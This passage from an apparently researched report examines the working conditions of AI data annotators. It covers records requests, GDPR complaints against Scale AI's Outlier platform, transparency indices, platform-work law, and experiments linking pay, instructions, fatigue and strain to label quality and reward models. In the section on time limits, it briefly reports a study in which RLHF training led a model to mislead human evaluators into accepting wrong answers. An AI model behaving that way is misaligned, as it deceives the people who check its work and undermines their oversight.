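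Teleperformance also told Worker 2 that it had deleted other records, such as attendance, leave and performance reviews, because it removes them 12 or 20 months after deactivating an employee's account. Someone would need attendance records to prove unpaid overtime. Annotators who want to use this method should therefore request their records while employed or soon after they leave, although current employees have the most to fear from annoying their employer.

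### What the contracts revealed

Fairwork had read some of Sama's contracts with the company's cooperation, but Tighanimine and colleagues could examine individual clauses without that cooperation, using three contracts and one appointment letter.

Both Teleperformance documents gave the job title as a grade of customer representative, as the moderators' union had reported. One of the two workers was told when he was hired that he would only translate text from his local language. He ended up moderating content and training new staff, which exposed him to potentially traumatic material. Sama's main contract listed no tasks. One worker also received a description of the "scope of work", which included "reports of potentially abusive content" among duties such as resolving inquiries "empathetically". The description did not use the phrase "content moderation" or warn of psychological risk.

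Teleperformance set the working week at 45 to 48 hours and reserved the right to require more. Sama's contracts required employees to work outside business hours as necessary, without extra pay. One Sama worker's contract was renewed twice for a year each time, then for one week, then for three months.

Basic pay at Teleperformance was 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month for one worker and 36,000 for the other, including a housing allowance. The Sama workers each had a salary of 40,000 shillings plus a 20,000 allowance. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of monthly pay for meeting targets, but none of the contracts stated the targets. A worker on 30,000 shillings could therefore gain or lose 6,000 a month under a formula he had never seen. One Sama employee's annual review gave her a performance rating of 0 and a 1,400-shilling pay rise.

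The non-disclosure agreements required workers to keep information about employees and the company's operations confidential until five years after their jobs ended. Sama could ask a court for money and for an order silencing anyone who broke the agreement. The researchers warn that workers may need a lawyer before they use the documents they have recovered. A worker can therefore have a legal right to a document and still take a risk by showing it to a journalist or an auditor.

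These documents are good evidence of what the companies promised and what powers they reserved, but much weaker evidence of what happened. The workers said they had to stay until they had cleared the queue, sometimes after public transport had stopped for the night, but a contract can't prove this without attendance records. The sample also includes only five workers, all of whom had already spoken publicly about their jobs, and they were moderators, not people hired to compare model answers.

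Outsiders could still learn a good deal from subject access requests if more annotators made them. If 200 annotators at one vendor requested their payslips and timesheets, a union could calculate what that group had earned per hour. The union would have to find those annotators first. It also would not learn what the lab had paid the vendor, because a subject access request covers only data about the person who makes it.

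### The complaints against Outlier

Outlier, a platform owned by the US company Scale AI, is much closer to the market for preference labels. Its freelancers write prompts and rank chatbot answers, and clients include Meta (which owns 49 per cent of Scale), OpenAI and Google. On 27 October 2026, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers.

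Each complaint is on behalf of one worker. Two went to the Austrian data protection authority and one each to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale has no main establishment in the EU. Four authorities may therefore have to examine much the same facts separately.

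According to the complaints, Outlier never replied to four of the workers, who had requested their personal data at various times from December 2025 to May 2026. The workers live in the EU, where the right of access is far clearer than in Nairobi, yet Sama's former employees in Africa gained more from using that right.

The other allegations concern tracking and identity checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, up to 19 trackers followed people while they worked. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the recorded mouse movements and keystrokes could be turned into a video of the whole session. The Dutch complaint includes a record of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 that shows connections to Fullstory, LinkedIn, Google and others. noyb also alleges that TikTok and Facebook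 received data such as workers' IP addresses and details of the pages they had open. Workers had to send identity documents and face videos to a company called Persona, and to repeat the check without being told why.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Scale told Reuters it discloses its practices and requires consent. Scale said the tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and ensure accurate pay. Workers on some projects also use a separate screen-recording program, which Scale said they choose to switch on.

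Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) supports part of this defence by disclosing the selfies, the identity documents, Persona's role and the sharing of personal information with advertising networks. But disclosing a practice doesn't make it lawful. The policy gives the company's "legitimate interest" in reducing fraud as the legal basis for identity checks. For biometric data used to identify someone, the GDPR normally requires something more specific, such as explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if refusing means losing paid work, although the policy mentions an alternative check in some circumstances.

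The screen recorder raises a similar difficulty. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the recorder's notice, dated 19 August 2026, relies on legitimate interests under the GDPR and explicitly not on consent. Annotators can refuse the recorder, but then they can't start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it.

No regulator had found that Scale broke the law when Popular AI wrote on 3 November. noyb wants the authorities to investigate, consider fines and examine how the platform assigns tasks. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab, told Reuters that it offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Earning one would mean completing a task about every seven minutes for 24 hours without a break. If he is right, the bonus rules matter to the labs as well as to data protection lawyers, because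 they reward speed over care.

### Records that verify work also expose workers

Several of the checks that labs want depend on records of this kind. A screen recording, for example, might catch someone pasting both answers into ChatGPT. Vendors also have reason to worry about who is behind an account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, with an advertisement that showed a dashboard associated with Outlier. (Whether identity checks can prove who is in a rater pool is a separate question.)

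The same records could help annotators. A log that started when a person opened the platform would show how long they waited for tasks, and they could use it to claim pay for the unpaid time that many reported in the US union survey. But the vendor now keeps the log and decides what it proves. Under Scale's notice, its software can take a screenshot about once a minute, including any open private messages. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld payment, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

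Scale deletes screen captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. This protects privacy, but a company has a month to answer a subject access request. By the time an annotator gets a reply, Scale may have deleted the captures showing hours of honest work and kept those that looked suspicious. Keeping all captures for longer would solve this problem, but it would also make the surveillance worse.

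It would make more sense to keep different records for different purposes. To check hourly pay, an auditor needs records of payments and of when each person logged in, received tasks and logged out, but not keystrokes. Vendors could keep these timesheets for several years and give annotators a copy every week, while keeping screen images only briefly and only on projects that need them. Advertising trackers from TikTok or Facebook don't help verify anyone's work.

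Scale's policy allows it to share a worker's name, location, education and CV details with customers, partly to show that it has confirmed the worker's identity. A lab that wants to know whether its annotators are qualified nurses could instead get confirmation from an independent checker, without learning their names. The lab would have to trust the checker, but the annotators would give up much less privacy.

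### What labs disclose without a legal duty

Labs could publish a good deal about annotation, such as the names of their vendors and the range of hourly pay, without exposing any individual. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers reveal about their models and how they build them. A developer gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, out of 100.

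The original 2023 index had seven indicators on "data labour". They covered whether the developer used human labour, who employed the workers, where they lived, what they earned, what instructions they received, what protections they had, and which outside firms were involved. All ten companies assessed that year were opaque on the subject. Several disclosed more in 2024, but some of the new information was that they didn't use human labour.

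Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, merged these indicators into a broader group on how companies acquire data. Three of the 12 indicators in that group now deal with new data produced by people:

- **Sources.** The developer names its five main sources of this data.
- **Instructions.** The developer discloses what it told the people who produced the data.
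- **Labour practices.** The developer explains how these people are paid, where they are and what protections they have.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. These totals are a poor guide to what a company reveals about annotators, because one that disclosed nothing about human-generated data could still score 97. But the index reports that companies tended to do badly on data acquisition as a whole.

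The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. It fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several. They also found companies withholding information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its training compute and energy use. Only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report in 2025, compared with 74 per cent the year before.

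This supports the case for legal disclosure, because nothing stopped these companies from publishing less once they no longer saw an advantage in disclosure. IBM's score also suggests that secrecy isn't technically necessary, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies were consistently more open than those selling to consumers. A bank can question a company about its model before signing a contract, but someone using a free chatbot has no bargaining power.

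### New rules for platforms and their customers

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted Convention 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty developed from a 2025 draft that would require platforms to give workers clear information about their pay and tell them which automated systems monitor them or affect their access to work. Platforms would also have to offer a written explanation and a human review of important automated decisions.

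The draft covered online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, so it included data labelling through a platform such as Outlier. It probably didn't cover employees in an outsourcing firm's office, because supervisors assign their work under ordinary employment contracts.

A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. ILO members must normally submit a new convention to their parliament or another competent authority within a year, or 18 months in exceptional cases, but they don't have to ratify it. ILO conventions usually take effect 12 months after a second country ratifies, so Convention 193 could not apply anywhere before the middle of 2027. Each country that ratifies will then need national laws and inspectors to carry it out. The United States, where most of the leading labs are based, has ratified very few ILO conventions.

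The EU's Platform Work Directive is further along. It became law in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must explain their automated monitoring and decision systems to workers, to workers' representatives and, on request, to the authorities. They must also disclose how many people work through them and those workers' average weekly hours and income. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker is entitled to written reasons. A platform that suspended annotators purely because software had flagged a screenshot would break this rule.

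The directive also makes it easier for workers to prove they are employees. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The directive is less strict about identity checks. Platforms may not search for a person's face in a database of many people, but they may compare it with an earlier picture of the same person if the check is otherwise lawful.

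These rights cover platform work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An Outlier annotator in Vienna can use them against a company in San Francisco, but an annotator in Nairobi working on the same project can't.

The EU's due diligence directive could reach further down the supply chain. It requires large companies to look for human rights abuses by their suppliers and to prevent or end them, so it goes beyond disclosure. But the EU has weakened and delayed it since 2024. It now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with over €1.5 billion in EU turnover. These companies don't have to comply until July 2029. The revision also removed the EU-wide rule on when victims can sue.

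Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are clearly large enough to be covered. Whether a younger lab is covered will depend on its European sales. Companies should generally ask suppliers with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if they can't reasonably get it elsewhere. This spares small firms some paperwork, but many annotation vendors are small, and information about what their workers earn is rarely available anywhere else.

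### Disclosure that nobody can check or use

Sceptics doubt that publishing more information will change much. New York City's Local Law 144 is a warning. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias, publish the results and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so outsiders couldn't tell whether an employer that published nothing was breaking the law or had nothing to publish.

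Tighanimine and colleagues apply the same term, "null compliance", to the obstacles the moderators encountered. Vague definitions could cause even more trouble in a disclosure law for AI labs. A vendor could try to leave out anyone with a misleading job title, and a platform could report average hourly pay without counting unpaid waiting time. Legislators would have to define workers by the tasks they do, and working time as all time at the computer.

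Somebody also has to check the disclosed figures. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that contacts with Ireland's data protection regulator rose by 45 per cent in 2025 and reached 60 per cent above their 2024 level in early 2026. Other European authorities are also seeing an increase, and an official attributed much of it to people drafting complaints with language models. These models could help an annotator write a good subject access request, but if a vendor ignores the request, a regulator with a growing backlog may take years to act.

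Proof does not guarantee a remedy either. A moderator with a copy of an unfair contract still needs a lawyer, a court that will hear the case and an employer able to pay. Now that Sama is winding down, its former workers may find it harder to obtain more records or collect compensation.

Supporters reasonably answer some of this by pointing out that disclosure can be useful even if the public never reads it, provided it reaches someone with the power to act. Uber drivers in France and Switzerland have used subject access requests to challenge how the company's software managed them, and a French supreme court ruling in 2025 helped clarify how workers can use data protection law in employment disputes. A union could use payslips to bargain, and a lab could use them to hold a vendor to its contract.

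Disclosure rules are also harder to evade when several parties hold overlapping records. Suppose a lab had to name its vendors and publish the minimum they pay per hour, including waiting time. If every annotator received a timesheet and a payslip, any of them could check the published figure against their own pay. A labour inspector could then compare a complaint with the vendor's payroll, and the lab could not claim it had never heard of the vendor. None of the laws described here requires all of this from a lab, and the parts they do require mostly protect people working in Europe.

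## Do pay, pressure and distress change what a model learns?

Disclosure laws, certificates and worker-driven monitoring all cost labs and vendors money, so a lab may reasonably ask whether they improve its model. The reasons for auditing working conditions are purely ethical unless poor conditions affect the labels. If they do, an audit is also a form of quality control, and it might warn of errors that label tests miss.

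A working condition affects the model a lab releases only if it changes the labels and that change persists through the training of the reward model and then of the released model. Most experiments test only the effect on labels, by changing one feature of the job, such as pay, and counting the annotators' mistakes. Only a few have gone on to train models on the resulting labels.

### Pay and bonuses

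In an early study, Mason and Watts (2009) found that online workers did more tasks when each one paid more, but the quality of their work did not improve. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), they suspected an anchoring effect, in which people judge fair pay by whatever they are offered, so a higher offer doesn't feel generous.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They hired 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents. The researchers then randomly offered some people an unconditional bonus of a dollar, others a dollar only if they found 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found, and the rest no bonus. Both bonuses led people to find 1.3 more mistakes on average,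 but workers cost an average of 97 cents each with the conditional bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional one.

Fear of rejection may explain why people worked harder for a dollar they seemed sure to get anyway. Buyers on Mechanical Turk can reject work and pay nothing, and these workers didn't know how many spelling mistakes they had to find. Ho and colleagues told half of them that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay. Without a bonus, people with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than people without it. The researchers infer that fear of rejection had been driving some of the effort, and that higher pay gave people more to lose. In most earlier studies that found no effect, they argue, the tasks were easy or the instructions had already made clear what buyers expected. The result is evidence against the view that security always improves labels, although guaranteed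 basic pay for finding one spelling mistake offers much less security than a permanent contract.

Higher basic pay also helped in a second experiment, in which people looked for differences between pairs of pictures, and a conditional bonus helped more. But bonuses didn't help people transcribe recordings of heavily accented speech, and did little for people reading handwriting. Ho and colleagues think money helps only when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that trying harder produces better work. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with finding another 0.42 mistakes, while people who spent longer on the recordings did no better.

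Preference labelling probably includes some tasks that take a lot of effort and some that take little. Checking the claims in a long answer is hard work, so better pay could well improve those labels. Choosing between two accurate replies that differ in tone is much easier, and there is little reason to expect better pay to change the choice.

Changes in pay may matter more than its level. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a bonus by itself affected neither quality nor effort, though Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay and that no group worked without one. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger and fell if it was smaller. A vendor that cuts its rates halfway through a project may therefore get worse labels,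 even if new workers would have found the lower rate acceptable.

Very high pay can also reduce the quality of work. In *Crowd IQ* (2012), Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers a standard IQ test and found that performance didn't rise steadily with pay. A likely reason, given by a worker quoted in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), is that people rush through very well-paid tasks before others take them all. This problem comes from making annotators compete for tasks, and a vendor could avoid it by reserving a fixed share for each person.

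These experiments may understate what better wages do. Ho and colleagues randomised pay only among people who had already accepted a job or signed up for future ones, to isolate pay's effect on effort. In an ordinary labour market, pay also affects who applies and who stays. A vendor that doubled its wages might get better labels mainly because its experienced annotators stopped leaving.

Whether people know their work has a purpose also affects its quality. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), people marked the centres of cells in images. Quality was 7.2 per cent lower among those who knew the researchers would throw their work away. Those who were told it served a purpose did only slightly better than usual, and only in the United States. On this evidence, telling annotators what their labels are for would be considerate but wouldn't improve the labels much.

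### Instructions, extra work and tools

Clear instructions seem to improve accuracy more than a modest bonus does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people to judge whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. They randomly assigned each person one of three sets of instructions. People with detailed rules, such as a requirement that ramps have a handrail, were 85.6 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 76.8 per cent with incomplete rules and 74.9 per cent with only the general standard that a wheelchair user should need no help. Half the annotators could also earn £3 for getting at least eight out of ten randomly selected answers right. They were 80.1 per cent accurate, compared with 78.2 per cent for the others, and the gain was statistically significant only among people with detailed rules.

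Both results should be read cautiously. A researcher had used the detailed rules to produce the answer key, so people given the general standard lost marks for breaking rules they had never seen. The bonus came on top of generous pay (according to the paper, £4.50 for a study that took under five minutes on average), so the result is poor evidence of what would happen if an annotator's wage rose from $2 an hour to $4. The bonus did lead people to spend 27 per cent longer on each image, but annotators paid by the task would not be paid for that extra time.

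Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of extra work. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports, but the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Half the annotators only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type corrections missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. This advantage disappeared when the researchers took other factors into account. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of annotators made no meaningful difference.

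The extra work changed which mistakes people made without making them less accurate overall. A lab that tracked only accuracy would have missed this change, but a model could still learn it. For example, if a vendor requires a written explanation whenever an annotator marks an answer as unsafe, busy annotators may mark fewer answers as unsafe, and the reward model will then learn to be more lenient.

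*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how a change in annotators' working methods affected the reward model. The same annotators labelled three sets of preference pairs. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also had a language model's notes on the type of task, what a good answer needed and how to judge it. For the third, they followed a full protocol and could use search engines and AI models, but couldn't let these tools decide for them. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set, starting from one that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

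| What annotators had | Reward model score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Guidance notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol and tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this test, the three sets had already produced reward models up to 0.6 points apart, so the choice of pairs could easily explain a gain of 0.4 but almost certainly not one of 3.2. The AI models that annotators consulted may account for some of the improvement, and the comparison didn't vary pay or hours. But it suggests that time limits matter, because an annotator with 90 seconds per item can't look anything up and so works much like the group that had only the conversation and the answers.

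*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a complete test. The study randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of the same job, marking hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. One version showed both questions on a single screen, and the others put them on separate screens, in different orders. Depending on the version, annotators called 51.6 to 59.0 per cent of tweets offensive and 26.8 to 33.5 per cent hate speech.

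Kern and colleagues then trained separate language models on the labels from each version, repeating the training ten times to reduce the effect of chance. The models made noticeably different predictions about tweets they hadn't seen. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between models about offensive language ranged from 0.68 to 0.90. Average accuracy varied less, staying between 77 and 80 per cent.

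The layout of a screen can therefore change what a model learns. The experiment may also have picked up fatigue. Annotators who judged all their tweets for offensive language first called 59.0 per cent of them offensive, compared with 54.4 per cent among those who judged them all for hate speech first. The researchers suggest that tired annotators may have done worse work in the second round. The order itself could also have had an effect, since a tweet may seem less offensive to someone who has just judged 50 of them for hate speech. Low pay played no part, since all the annotators earned a fixed wage above the US federal minimum.

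### Time limits and fatigue

Time pressure doesn't always produce more mistakes. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared participants who had a visible timer with others who didn't. Among those who had no AI help, the timer cut their time by about a third, but accuracy was 59 per cent with it and 58 per cent without it. There was limited evidence that pressure changed how people used AI advice. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes a similar experiment with limits of 10 and 25 seconds. Beck and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely more on an AI suggestion when they have less time. This is a concern for any lab that asks annotators to review a model's draft labels.

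Time limits that were once long enough may become too short as models improve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 per cent on questions about long texts and 18.3 per cent on programming problems. Everyone had a time limit, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors more time would have prevented. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends realistic time limits and pay that doesn't penalise careful work. This advice is sensible, but it rests more on argument than on a trial.

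The most detailed evidence on fatigue comes from a small observational study. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students judge the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over seven batches, the students' agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, as people do when they stop thinking about each item. The students did most of their speeding up before agreement began to fall sharply, so speed doesn't explain the decline.

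Something other than fatigue may explain part of the decline in agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and only 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Three people working separately would rarely reach the same tweet in the same minute so many times. The students may have sat together and compared answers early on, even though they were supposed to work independently. If so, agreement fell partly because they stopped doing this. Abdulmumin and colleagues point to university deadlines, which spread the work over more days.

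A person's attention can fail suddenly while labelling. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines labels from 2,571 people who sorted small pictures into categories. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse abruptly. Another improved, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked these two cases because they were striking, and average accuracy was 94.9 per cent, so the cases don't show how common such declines are.

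Only one of these fatigue studies used preference labels. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compares an ordinary choice between two answers with a more elaborate format. It reports that annotators using the elaborate format were 15.7 per cent faster and that their performance declined less over long sessions. Each format had only five annotators, so one unusually diligent person could account for much of the difference.

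Mood, like tiredness, may affect how people label. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one annotator said they might decide that a post wasn't hate speech on a day when "I hate how sensitive the whole world is". Another had to walk away from the computer about every half hour when labelling such material, but not during other work. These accounts don't show how many labels changed, but they suggest that the same person might label the same item differently after a bad day.

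### The rater state hypothesis

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that annotators under prolonged strain start to prefer chatbot answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and postpone practical advice. A strained annotator might then be more likely to choose the sympathetic reply to the user panicking about a presentation. "Rater state" here means an annotator's mood, attention and strain while labelling, as distinct from lasting traits such as political beliefs.

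Strain could affect preference labels in two ways. A vendor might move people between safety work, where they see violent or abusive material, and ordinary comparisons. Or annotators might see distressing material in the comparisons themselves, because users tell chatbots about abuse and self-harm. The two researchers acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. They offer no data showing that strain has shifted any preference dataset, and the figures in their example are illustrative.

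The mathematics shows what would follow if they were right. Suppose that annotators would normally choose answer A with probability p, and that strain raises this to p + d. If a fraction f of the labels comes from strained annotators, the average is

(1 − f)p + f(p + d) = p + fd

If a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators (f = 0.2) and strain raises their chance of choosing a particular answer by 15 percentage points (d = 0.15), the average moves by 3 points. Two answers that would have split annotators evenly then split them 53 to 47. Buying more labels doesn't remove this shift. The lab can measure the split to within about 3 points with 1,000 independent labels and to within about 0.3 with 100,000, but both estimates will center on 53 instead of 50.

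Random clicking by annotators weakens the measured preference but doesn't change which answer is the favourite, whereas a shift towards one answer can. For example, if 49 per cent of annotators would normally choose one of two answers, a shift of three percentage points towards it makes it the favourite.

### From a shifted label to a changed model

The reward model turns the new split into a difference in scores. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it moves from zero to

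ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

How much this matters depends on the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the ideal solution to the training problem, the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. An extra 0.12 in the score therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ). With λ = 0.1, that is

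e^(0.12/0.1) = e^1.2 ≈ 3.3

A model that would otherwise have given the two answers equally often now gives the favoured one about 77 per cent of the time. With a stronger penalty of λ = 1, the split would be about 53 to 47. A small shift in the labels can therefore cause a large shift in the model's answers, but only if the lab uses a weak penalty.

The same process also magnifies genuine preferences, so the factor of 3.3 is less alarming than it sounds. If 73 per cent of people prefer an answer, its score is about 1 point higher, and with λ = 0.1 training multiplies its odds by around 22,000. An unwanted shift of 0.12 is too small to reverse that preference. It would matter for pairs on which people are nearly evenly divided, which *How Humans Help LLMs* found to be common. Real training also stops short of the ideal solution, and labs combine several kinds of feedback, so nobody can calculate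 the size of the effect in a released model from the formula.

### Why a thousand annotators may count as forty-eight

Annotators in one office share managers, targets and often the same upsetting material. If they have a bad week together, their labels may shift together. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which for groups of equal size is

1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between colleagues' answers. The correlation is 0 if one person's answer doesn't help predict a colleague's, and 1 if colleagues always agree. Dividing the number of annotators by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. The results below are for one label each from 1,000 annotators in groups of 200.

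| Correlation between colleagues | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 334 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 40.8 | 25 |

With 48 independent people, the lab can measure an even split only to within about 14 points either way, so it is unlikely to notice a shift of 3 points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the correlations of 0.1 and 0.2 for illustration, and they say that nobody has directly measured the real figure among RLHF annotators. It could be much lower, but even a correlation of 0.01 would leave the lab with only a third of the information it expected.

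Correlation makes the measurement less precise, but the average shift is still f times d. If each office has its own good and bad weeks, a lab can average them out by spreading the work over more offices. But if low pay or tight deadlines push annotators everywhere in the same direction, neither adding offices nor testing the reward model on spare labels from the same people will help.

### Five predictions and their rivals

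Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, which differ in who could test them.

| Prediction | Who could test it |
|---|---|
| The longer annotators have been exposed to distressing material, the more they prefer unconditional validation. | Only someone with individual annotators' records, which labs and vendors hold |
| Models show this style most on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and least on neutral questions. | Anyone who can use the models |
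| Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones. | Outsiders, if labs disclose the conditions |
| On prompts about distress, affected models offer much more validation than practical advice. | Outsiders, if labs disclose the conditions |
| On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a stock refusal. | Outsiders, if labs disclose the conditions |

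To measure the balance between validation and advice, the researchers would count the sentences that affirm the user's feelings (V) and those that move on to solutions (R), and calculate (V + 1)/(R + 1). An answer with three affirming sentences and one suggestion scores 2, and one with one affirming sentence and three suggestions scores 0.5.

They also plan a pilot on three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, using 200 prompts and five answers to each. The pilot can show whether the measurements are reliable, but it can't test the effect of annotators' strain. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied preference ratings for new comparisons used to train one of the versions, so if the style appears, it may have come from GPT-4o. In the same way, a bias that began with strained annotators could pass from one model to another after people were no longer involved.

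A model might sound emotionally intense for many other reasons. Its developer may have wanted it to, and instructions added after training can also change its tone. A voice interface can make the same words feel warmer, and users may imagine feelings that aren't there. The prediction about emotional prompts is a particularly weak test because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with a rival in which training makes a model equally warm on every subject. A competent designer would want a model to be warmer to a bereaved user than to someone converting miles to kilometres, so finding that pattern would be weak evidence that tired annotators caused it. The researchers accept that it wouldn't establish the cause.

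The direction of the effect is also uncertain. The annotator who was sick of everyone's sensitivity became less sympathetic in a bad mood. If strain makes some people crave comfort and others lose patience, their shifts will partly cancel, and the average d could be close to zero. The labels would still be noisier, but the model wouldn't learn a particular emotional style from them. This kind of cancellation seems at least as likely as the proposed pattern.

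### An experiment that would settle it

The evidence that instructions and tools affect labels is already strong enough to justify labs checking both as part of quality control. The case for checking pay is weaker, and the case for checking distress is still mostly conjecture. An experiment like the one by Kern and colleagues could test whether pay and distress affect labels if it varied working conditions instead of screen layouts.

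A vendor would randomly assign annotators to different conditions, such as tight and generous time limits, and give every group the same pairs of answers and the same instructions. Researchers would train several reward models on each group's labels, using the same number of labels each time, and compare how the models score new pairs. They would then use each reward model to train a copy of the same chatbot. People would judge the copies' answers without knowing which copy was which.

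The cost would be manageable. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 53 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about 4,350 independent labels. Labels from the same person aren't independent. If each annotator supplied 100 labels, with a correlation of 0.02 between them, the design effect would be about 3, so each group would need roughly 13,000 labels from 130 people. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per label, two groups would cost at least $26,000, or $260,000 at $10 a label. Both figures are below the $500,000 he gives as an example of a smallish data contract. If strain moved an individual's choices by 15 points, far fewer labels would be enough to detect it, because everyone in one group would work under the condition being tested.

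Deliberately distressing people would be wrong, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that even milder studies of stress would need ethical review. A vendor could instead randomly choose half the teams already doing difficult work to get longer breaks, counselling or a limit on disturbing material, and give the other teams the same improvements a few months later. To study pay, the vendor could advertise the same job at two wages and let people choose whether to apply, which would capture the effect on recruitment that Ho and colleagues set aside.

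As a simpler first step, a lab could show annotators the same close comparisons early and late in a shift and check whether their choices tend to move in one direction. This would take a few hundred repeated items and no new contracts. It would reveal the effects of a long day but not of months of strain. To study those, researchers would need the vendor's records of who had worked on what.

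## Does it matter who the annotators are, and can it be proved?

A lab might want annotators from many countries, annotators with medical degrees, or annotators who share its own researchers' tastes. The right choice depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possibilities. Under the extension model, annotators make the choices the designers would have made if they had time. Under the evidence model, annotators tell the lab something it doesn't know, either a fact or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, annotators have some right to settle a question because they represent the public, and the lab should follow their decision even if it disagrees.

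The examples and the choice of annotators in this table follow Coyne. The last column lists what a lab would have to prove for each purpose.

| Purpose of the labels | Example | Who should annotate | What the lab would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who choose as the designers would | High agreement with the designers on new examples |
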